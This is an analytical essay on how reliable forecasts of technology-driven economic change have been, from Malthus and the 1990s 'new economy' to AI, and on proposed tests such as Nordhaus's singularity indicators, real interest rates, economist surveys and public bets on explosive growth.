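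Hinton's advice turned out much worse. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports official projections that radiology jobs will grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Training in radiology takes five or six years, so hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would have faced an even worse shortage from about 2021. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis.

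The usual explanation, which Charles Jones gives, is that radiologists do more than read scans. Diagnosis takes up about a third of their time, and the rest goes to tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. This explains why the profession survives, but not why it grew. If AI had taken over all the reading, the same radiologists could have handled about 50 percent more cases. Case loads rose by only 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would probably have needed fewer radiologists. AI therefore seems not to have taken over most of the reading.

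Rules cause some of the delay. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and companies need new approval when they retrain a model. Insurers also worry that one faulty model could harm many patients at once.

Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. A living canary shows that the air is safe, though a dead one may have died of something else. He takes the survival of radiologists as a reason for more confidence that AI will not displace workers in general. But rules that require a licensed person to sign off protect radiologists and not translators or junior programmers, so radiology is weaker evidence about those jobs.

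### The new economy of the 1990s

The best candidate for a correct claim that "this time is different" is the "new economy" thesis of the late 1990s. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, believed that information technology was raising productivity faster than the official figures showed. If so, firms could raise wages and output without raising prices much, and the Fed could let the boom continue. According to Axios, this belief led the Fed to resist raising interest rates.

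Greenspan was right that the data understated productivity growth. Statisticians later revised the 1996 figure sharply upward, and growth then stayed near 3 percent until about 2004. Inflation remained low even as unemployment fell to about 4 percent, though cheap imports and a growing supply of workers also helped hold it down.

Alan Greenspan said in a January 2000 speech that people looking back from 2010 might see a "once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation" or just another speculative bubble, and that both might prove partly true. Both did, since technology shares crashed within months but productivity grew quickly for several more years before slowing.

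According to an opinion article in the Gulf Times, John Chambers, the chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, predicted at Davos in 2000 that the American economy would grow by 5 percent a year for the foreseeable future and that the internet would make up half of GDP by 2010. The economy grew by about 1.8 percent a year in that decade, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated the internet's share of GDP in 2010 at 4.7 percent.

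The crash did little to change his mind. Cisco's *Broadband Internet Adoption Could Double U.S. Living Standards in 15 Years* (2001) reports that he returned to Davos a year later with a forecast that implies growth of about 4.7 percent a year, but this time he said only that it could happen. In September 2008, ten days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, siliconindia's *Cisco CEO predicts new era of productivity* (2008) reported his prediction that productivity would grow by 3 to 5 percent a year over the next decade, but it grew by about half the lower figure.

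Chambers and Greenspan were looking at the same technology in the same years. Hours worked were growing by about 1 percent a year, so economic growth of 5 percent would have required productivity to rise by about 4 percent a year indefinitely. Productivity actually rose by about 3 percent a year during the surge, which lasted a decade. Chambers also sold the equipment that the boom depended on, which gave him a reason to be optimistic.

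The Gulf Times article goes further, arguing that no wave of digital technology so far has measurably affected medium-term growth. This seems inconsistent with a decade in which productivity grew at twice its earlier rate. The claim is more accurate if "medium-term" means several decades, because the surge and the slowdown partly cancel out over that period. Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that computing raised productivity faster and by more than steam power did in its early years.

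The article also gives a reason a correct claim about technology might look wrong in the growth figures. When two law firms both use AI to prepare a case, each has to do more to keep up, and their clients may be no better off. Conversely, a drug that becomes very cheap once its patent expires may save many lives and add almost nothing to GDP. These are reasonable objections to GDP as a measure of welfare, but they don't make a forecast like Chambers's correct, because it was about GDP.

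### Forecasts of continuity that failed

Malthus and Ricardo made perhaps the most instructive errors of this kind. In 1798 Malthus argued that population could double every 25 years while food supply grew only by a constant amount, so hunger, disease or later marriage would always limit population, and most people would stay poor. Ricardo argued in 1817 that feeding more people would push farming onto worse land, which would raise rents and reduce profits until investment stopped. He accepted that better machines and farming methods could delay this, and he didn't say when it would happen.

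Malthus and Ricardo accurately described how economies had grown in the past. For thousands of years, extra output had mostly supported more people. But this pattern was ending as they wrote. In the nineteenth century, the population of England and Wales grew from about 9 million to more than 32 million, while real wages roughly doubled.

Their error took decades to show. Kishtainy reports that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, and that wages didn't begin to keep pace with output until after the middle of the century. An economist who checked Malthus's predictions in 1840 would have found wages still lagging and might have declared him right. This supports the claim that a good record in one regime is weak evidence about the next. Even the largest known change took about two generations to reach ordinary workers.

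The 1973 slowdown was a break in the other direction. The commission that correctly rejected the Triple Revolution's claims also expected recent trends to continue. In the introduction to its report, the chairman wrote that productivity growth of about 3 percent a year might continue or even accelerate over the next decade. From 1974, growth was only about half that, and economists still disagree about why. The commission's forecast was too high, but enthusiasm for a new technology did not cause the error, so errors like this are not proof of technological hype.

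Official forecasters have made the opposite error about solar power, underestimating its growth. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The agency's main scenarios assumed that governments would adopt few new policies, so it can fairly say these were not predictions. But it kept projecting that yearly installations would soon level off, long after such projections had repeatedly proved wrong. New factories made panels cheaper, which increased demand and led to more factories. The agency gave too little weight to this feedback in its scenarios.

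Covid vaccines arrived much sooner than a seemingly reliable historical record suggested they would. The fastest vaccine until then, Merck's mumps vaccine, had taken about four years to develop. In July 2020 Merck's chief executive, Kenneth Frazier, said that people who promised a Covid vaccine by the end of the year did the public a "grave disservice". Britain authorized the first fully tested Covid vaccine on December 2, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

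New technology accounts for only part of that speed. Researchers had worked for years on related viruses and on vaccines made from messenger RNA, which they could design within days. But the vaccines still had to be tested in tens of thousands of people. Governments paid companies to build production lines before the results were in, companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and the virus was so widespread that trials quickly recorded enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked. The four-year figure had mostly reflected waiting and financial caution, which people could reduce once they had a strong enough reason.

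This case bears on the claim that testing will slow AI-driven invention. Testing takes time partly because of biology and partly because of budgets and paperwork, and only the biology sets a firm limit. But it took a global emergency to remove the other delays, and medicine has not generally moved at that speed since.

Forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress at times. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked paid forecasters to predict the best AI scores on several tests a year later. They expected 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best score was 50.3 percent. However, progress in making image recognition resist deliberate tampering was somewhat slower than they had predicted. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal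 performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave a 2.3 percent chance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved it in July 2025.

These results are fairly good evidence that recent forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about AI in general, since some forecasters in the same decade predicted that self-driving cars would arrive much sooner than they did.

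### Which forecasts people remember

These 13 cases are not a random sample. People tend to remember forecasts that were dramatic, precise and wrong, especially if the forecaster was famous. When a bold forecast comes true, the result soon seems obvious. In 1960, the year of Simon's famous sentence, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider predicted that people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. That describes much of office work today, but hardly anyone cites it as a claim that computers would change work.

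Selective memory can make claims that "this time is different" seem much less reliable than they are. Suppose that 20 of 100 such claims come true, and that people remember 80 percent of the failures but only 20 percent of the successes. They will remember 64 failures and 4 successes, and conclude that such claims come true about 6 percent of the time rather than 20 percent.

Retelling also makes failures look worse. Muehlhauser finds that writers often exaggerate the hype in early AI forecasts. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained other errors, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27 percent expected human-level AI within twenty years, while 42 percent thought it would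 take more than fifty.

Some well-informed people were skeptical. In the early 1960s Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought that machines smarter than people would take a long time to arrive, if they arrived at all. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had studied the field for more than 40 hours at the time would probably have agreed with Shannon. A famous failed forecast shows that some experts were wrong, but it doesn't show that experts as a group were.

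Selection can also make skeptics seem wrong more often than they were. Investors and technology companies like to repeat stories of skeptics who dismissed the telephone or the internet, and the forecasts for solar power and the Covid vaccine are well known because they were so far off. Nobody keeps a list of the dull but correct forecasts that little would change, though there must be many.

The sample is also too small to estimate a success rate. Of the table's seven claims of a break, only Greenspan's was largely right. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from less than 1 percent to 58 percent. The cases also aren't independent, since Simon, Good and Minsky belonged to the same small field and were optimistic for similar reasons. In a larger collection of published AI forecasts, Muehlhauser finds that about 70 percent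 come from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

### Real changes and wrong forecasts

It is more useful to ask where each forecast went wrong. A forecast that a technology will change the economy is right only if the technology can do what the forecaster says, does enough of the whole job to matter, and has an economic effect of the predicted size at the predicted time.

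Simon was wrong about the technology, because no machine in 1980 came close to what he described. The Triple Revolution committee was right that computers would become very powerful, but it mistook the first signs of that power for its full arrival. Hinton was largely right about what AI could do with a single image but wrong about how much of a radiologist's work that would replace. Chambers and Irving Fisher were right that industry had changed, but the change did not justify the figures they attached to it.

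The claimed difference was often at least partly real even when the forecast failed. Electric motors, computers and the internet were all unlike anything before them, so showing that AI is unlike earlier technologies is not enough to dismiss past forecasting errors.

Discounting all AI forecasts equally for past errors is also problematic. Much of the doubt about Simon's forecast concerned whether machines could do intellectual work at all, and that doubt is far weaker now that AI can design experiments more efficiently than experts on some research problems. Marking down a 2026 forecast because Simon was wrong in 1960 partly corrects for a problem that no longer exists. But it is still easy to repeat Hinton's mistake of seeing a system outperform professionals on a test and assuming that their jobs will soon be automated.

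The failed forecasts of continuity, about solar panels, vaccines and mathematical AI, underestimated how fast something specific would get better, cheaper or quicker. The failed claims of a break were mostly about broader results, such as employment, share prices or total output, which depend on many things besides the technology. This pattern comes from a handful of cases and has exceptions, including Simon's forecasts and those about self-driving cars. If the pattern holds, forecasts of what AI will be able to do deserve less skepticism than forecasts of its effect on GDP.

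## How the objections could be tested

Many earlier claims about technology were hard to score because they included no number or date, and the four objections often have the same weakness. Almost no evidence could refute the claim that AI is spreading fast, but the claim that industries using AI heavily will increasingly outperform the rest by the end of 2030 could easily prove false. An objection is testable if its supporters say what observation would count against it and when to look. This is difficult because very different futures can produce similar growth for decades, and both sides have ready explanations for unexpected results.

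### Futures that look alike for decades

Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of their simulation in which AI continues past patterns. The versions differ only in how many tasks machines can eventually do.

| Tasks that machines never take over | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|
| 3 percent of tasks | Falls to about 0.5 percent a year |
| A share that shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Keeps rising slowly |
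| None | Becomes explosive |

In this model, income per person follows almost the same path in all three cases for about 75 years. Growth eventually stalls or explodes depending on whether some tasks always need people, but researchers would not be able to tell which from growth figures until near the end of the century.

Fast change is much easier to detect. In the simulation where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth rises from about 4 to nearly 10 percent within twenty years, a clear break from the old trend.

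A rough calculation shows how large a change has to be. Suppose productivity growth typically swings by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, and each year's swing is independent of the last. A lasting rise in growth of d points then stands out from the noise, by the usual standard of two standard errors, after about

years needed = (3/d)²

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Years before it stands out |
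|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 1,800 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | about 19 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Growth of 15 percent instead of 2 | 13 | less than 1 |

The true waits are longer, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. National growth figures can therefore refute the highest forecasts fairly soon after their deadlines, but they can't confirm Acemoglu's. Testing for small effects requires comparing firms or industries.

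### Explanations that fit any result

An optimist who finds no productivity gain can say that firms are still reorganizing. Under the J-curve, productivity can fall at first, so neither a rise nor a fall counts against it unless someone specifies how long the fall should last. Skeptics can also appeal to delay. Karger and colleagues report that some economists defended modest growth forecasts by citing the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity. If AI becomes far more capable and growth stays at 2 percent, optimists can still predict a boom, while skeptics can treat the result as the usual pattern for new technology.

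People can also explain the same productivity gain in different ways. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics notes that output in American information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concludes that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. CSIS suspects instead that firms across the economy were still shedding workers hired during the pandemic. Brown accepts that explanation for earlier job cuts but not for recent ones. The two accounts make different predictions, since cuts that only reverse overhiring should stop once staffing returns to normal.

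The best remedy is to state the delay in advance, as Messer did when he predicted that AI would take five to eight years to show up in productivity data.

People could also explain away a failed forecast by pointing to flaws in GDP. Users of a free chatbot may benefit a great deal without adding much to measured output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) estimates this benefit by asking users how much money they would want to give up generative AI. The amounts individuals named rose between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly by July 2026. These answers may be unreliable, but because the estimate can fall, it provides a much better test than a general claim that GDP misses something.

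Some respondents who forecast high growth told Karger and colleagues that GDP might stop being a relevant measure, or might not count economic activity in space. They may be right, but a forecast of 15 percent GDP growth still has to be judged by GDP. Someone who thinks the gains will appear in another measure should forecast that measure.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests that take several of these problems into account. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; final version 2021) defines a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

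His model has two inputs, labor and information capital (computers and software). If firms can easily swap one for the other, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, they spend a growing share of their budgets on information capital as it improves. That capital helps produce more capital, and growth rises without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share of income shrinks, and better computers eventually make almost no difference.

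In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. An economy on this path should show warning signs long before then, and Nordhaus looked for six such signs in American data.

One of the six tests addresses mismeasurement. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that official figures missed an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians were undercounting improvements in computers, firms in other industries would be getting better equipment than the figures showed, so their measured TFP growth should speed up. He found no broad increase in that growth up to 2014. The test is clever because it draws a checkable prediction from Varian's claim. It is less informative about free services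 that go straight to consumers, because no other industry uses them as an input.

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a set of economic indicators for AI. One part, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), uses twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests. It compares their recent values with the range that pre-2020 data would suggest. An indicator at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence.

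| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor are easy to swap (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, with estimates near 1 | Not included, too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it reaches 80% only around 2100 | Strong |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not included, direction unclear |
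| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than 100 years from dominance | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Productivity growth is rising outside information technology | No | Not included, no regular estimates |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". He also checked consumer spending, since growth could speed up if people spent a growing share of their budgets on the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of budgets, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This result is consistent with the weak-links argument.

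His conclusion was reasonable given his data, but his dates are less reliable. He extended capital's share in a straight line, at 0.47 percentage points a year. In his own model, though, a rising capital share speeds up growth, which funds more capital and raises the share again. A straight line leaves out that feedback, so if the model is right, his dates are probably too late.

The excluded test of capital relative to output also shows that a sign can be ambiguous. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output before a singularity, but the Stanford researchers point out that each unit of capital might eventually produce much more, in which case output would grow faster than capital. If a rise and a fall in the ratio of capital to output could both be signs of a singularity, neither is much use as a test until someone specifies which should come first.

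In July 2026, the Stanford tracker rated six of its indicators neutral, four mild and two strong, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". By design, an indicator that hasn't changed still has about a 20 percent chance of scoring mild or strong. Luck alone would therefore produce two or three such scores among the twelve, rather than six. But the indicators overlap, since several measure information capital in different ways.

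The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of business assets made up of software and research, both of which have been rising for many years. The tracker compares recent values with the level of the trend in 2010, so it counts a continued increase as evidence even if nothing new has happened. Output, TFP and labor productivity growth, which measure the predicted result most directly, all received neutral ratings.

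The network-adjusted capital share is a less familiar indicator, but it may be the most useful for judging whether AI can replace labor. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital instead of labor across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be producing the product, its parts and the machines that make them without paid human work. In electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Companies may be buying enormous numbers of AI chips, but making those chips still requires human labor.

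### Interest rates as a measure of expectations

Unlike growth figures, which describe the past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in thirty years or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

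In its simplest form, the relation is

real interest rate = ρ + m + γ × g

where ρ measures impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction and g is expected growth in consumption per person. The value of γ measures how quickly extra money loses its usefulness as people get richer. If γ is 2, an extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When real rates were higher, growth tended to be higher over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar pattern when they used professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates where such bonds were scarce. They focused on long-term rates because high rates can slow growth in the short run by discouraging spending. The evidence is suggestive,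 but a few decades of data contain few independent twenty-year periods.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues had noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They thought this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly wrong. A rough calculation suggests another possibility, which is that investors think it has a modest chance. Suppose a boom or a catastrophe would make a bond's payment worthless to its owner, who would be either extremely rich or dead. If p is the chance of one or the other before the bond pays out, the yearly interest rate rises by about

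−ln(1 − p) / years until payment

For a 30-year bond, a 10 percent chance of explosive growth adds only 0.35 percentage points to the rate, a 20 percent chance adds 0.74 and a 50 percent chance adds 2.3. Low rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but they can't rule out that investors give it a 10 percent chance, because the effects of ordinary economic news could easily hide a difference of 0.35 points.

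Many other things move interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a dispute at the Federal Reserve in which one governor argued that tariffs were pushing the economy's natural interest rate down strongly, while another, Michael Barr, expected AI to push it up because firms would invest more and households would save less. Klein (2026) notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a higher starting point than today's. A rise in rates could therefore reflect an ordinary boom rather than a new growth regime. Haver Analytics finds that the recent rise isn't confined to the United States, where the AI boom is concentrated, which suggests at least some of it has other causes.

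Economists disagree about whether AI should raise interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world where the people who are wealthiest when AI arrives will control most of the automated labor. Households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and rates rise substantially. But a later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Because the two models predict opposite changes, a change in rates is hard to interpret without first choosing between them.

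Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

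In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If nothing had offset these declines, the 30 releases together would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which seems implausible. Andrews and Farboodi leave the cause open. AI might shift wealth toward people who save heavily, or make government debt safer by improving public finances. Either change would lead investors to accept lower rates without expecting slower growth. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also argues that the falls in rates may not be bad news for growth.

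Other market signals point the other way. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology companies' heavy spending on AI implies high expected growth, though with great uncertainty. Share prices don't settle the question, because faster growth would raise companies' future profits but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

Real rates can still help as one sign among several. The Stanford tracker's rating of ten-year real rates moved from neutral in its June version to mild evidence in July, although the wording of their description stayed the same. Before looking at the result, a forecaster using rates as a test should specify the bond, the size of the change and the other causes to rule out.

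### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Researchers can ask people what growth they expect under different assumptions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in each group was for the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms were 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

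Respondents also made forecasts for three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, AI is better than all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI costs no more than people do today and is as reliable.

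Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent. If progress were rapid, they expected annual growth of 3.5 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent chance that it would fall between 1 and 7 percent. An economy that grew by 3.5 instead of 2.5 percent a year would be about 25 percent larger by 2050.

Even when economists are told to assume AI that most people would consider astonishing, they add only about one point to their central forecast. This is not far from the 0.6 points a year that the weak-links argument gives for automating all cognitive work over thirty years. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can do a lot of physical work, so one point seems low unless adoption is very slow or the remaining tasks are very hard to automate.

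Tom Cunningham, who compiled forecasts of AI's economic impact in 2025, thought that people disagreed about the impact mainly because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. But when Karger and colleagues separated the two sources of variation in the forecasts, they found that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about how that progress would affect the economy.

An invented example shows how this works. Two economists both expect growth of 2.4 percent if AI progress isn't rapid.

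| | Economist A | Economist B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 10% | 30% |
| Growth if it happens | 3% | 7% |
| Overall growth forecast | 2.5% | 3.8% |

A's forecast would rise by about 0.1 percentage points if A adopted B's view of AI progress, and by 0.4 points if A instead adopted B's view of the economic effects. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

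Given this finding, even AI that did well on every benchmark might not change many economists' forecasts. But the finding probably overstates the case against Cunningham, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who accept the rapid scenario can still disagree about how far AI will advance over the following twenty years, and the survey would count that as a disagreement about economic effects.

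The survey will be a useful test because its forecasts have dates and its groups can be compared. If AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030, the following years will show whether economists were right to expect such a small effect. The 14 percent figure may already be out of date, because AI models have become much better at choosing research experiments since the survey began.

### Bets on growth

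Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, has staked money on these questions. He bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity in American private business outside farming would grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* notes that growth averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed the growth rate to rise by more than 60 percent. In early 2026 he was optimistic but had not claimed victory.

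The bet has a numerical threshold and a deadline, but its result will be of little use for judging generative AI's economic effect. Almost three of its ten years had passed when ChatGPT was released. Daniel Rock, another of the economists behind the J-curve, thinks Brynjolfsson will win, but credits the gains so far to the machine learning of the 2010s. Brynjolfsson could also win with growth just above 1.8 percent, far below the rate of the late 1990s, so a win would be weak evidence for a new growth regime.

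A bet from August 2026 concerns much faster growth. Moll, who doubts that double-digit growth will come soon, proposed it on the social network X. Under the agreed terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the optimists win if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, defined as the highest level reached at least a year earlier. Using the peak as the baseline prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. For example, an economy that shrank by 10 percent and then grew by 16 percent would be only about 4 percent above its old peak.

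The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. The terms describe these 4-to-1 odds as an implied probability of 20 percent. But 20 percent is the break-even point for both sides, not an estimate they share. MacAskill might think the chance is 60 percent and Moll might think it is 1 percent, and both would still expect to profit.

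The break-even probability of 20 percent also depends on a dollar being worth the same whoever wins, which may not be the case. If a boom made everyone so rich that an extra dollar was worth half as much, the break-even probability would be 33 percent. The payments rise with consumer prices, which protects against inflation but not this effect.

In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, again at 4 to 1, that world output would not rise 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. The loser pays whatever an investment made in American shares in July 2023 has become worth, because Caplan thought a fixed $2,000 would be trivial after explosive growth. He argues mainly that politics will prevent such growth, and asks how output could more than double in a year when builders wait a decade for permits. But Barnett needs only 30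 percent growth, a rate that would take more than two and a half years to double output.

The exact threshold matters in the August bet too. If income per person grew by 10 percent every year, it would almost double in seven years, and the optimists would still lose. A single jump of 15 percent would win them the bet, even if growth then returned to 2 percent. Neither result would reflect whether fast growth lasts, which is what most economists care about.

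If the optimists lost a bet, that would also be weaker evidence than if they won. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories, one in which 15 percent growth by 2033 has a 60 percent chance and one in which it has a 1 percent chance. If that growth occurs, their confidence in the optimistic theory should rise from 50 to 98 percent. If it doesn't, their confidence should fall only to 29 percent. A bet would provide no evidence if a catastrophe left nobody alive to see the result.

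### A test for each objection

The table below lists one proposed test for each objection. The dates and thresholds are matters of judgment, but supporters of an objection can propose different ones before the results are known.

The test for whether AI can replace human thinking uses the network-adjusted capital share. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a fall in labor's share of income a sure sign that firms are adopting AI agents. But labor's share was already falling before generative AI. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. A rise in the network-adjusted capital share in electronics, where it has been flat, would be easier to distinguish from this earlier trend. Researchers would still need to rule out other causes, such as higher profits from a chip shortage.

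The test uses open research questions to assess invention because AI already does well on problems with a clear score. It compares industries to assess diffusion, since national productivity can rise for many reasons.

The claim that AI could change the long-run growth rate has no date by which it must come true. Slow growth until 2033 would refute forecasts of a boom by then, but not Davidson's, which covers the whole century. The general claim couldn't be tested until machines did nearly all production and research. If growth then stayed below 5 percent for ten years, the claim would be very hard to defend.

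Growth in income per person could test the discount argument. If it exceeded 4 percent a year for five years, and the economy was not recovering from a recession, forecasters would have little reason to keep scaling AI forecasts down toward the old trend.

| Objection | Early indicator | Date | Present reading | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace human thinking across the economy | Capital's share of the full cost of electronics | End of 2035 | Flat or falling slightly | The share is no higher than in 2026 |
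| AI automates invention | Share of open research questions on which expert reviewers accept AI's work | End of 2030 | None of two | Reviewers still reject most of it |
| AI spreads faster because the infrastructure exists | Productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, compared with other industries | End of 2030 | Faster, but by about as much as before generative AI | The gap is no wider than before |
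| AI could change the long-run growth rate | Growth of real GDP per person above its previous peak | End of 2033 | Output growth near its historical average | No year reaches 15 percent, which refutes only the claim that the change is close |
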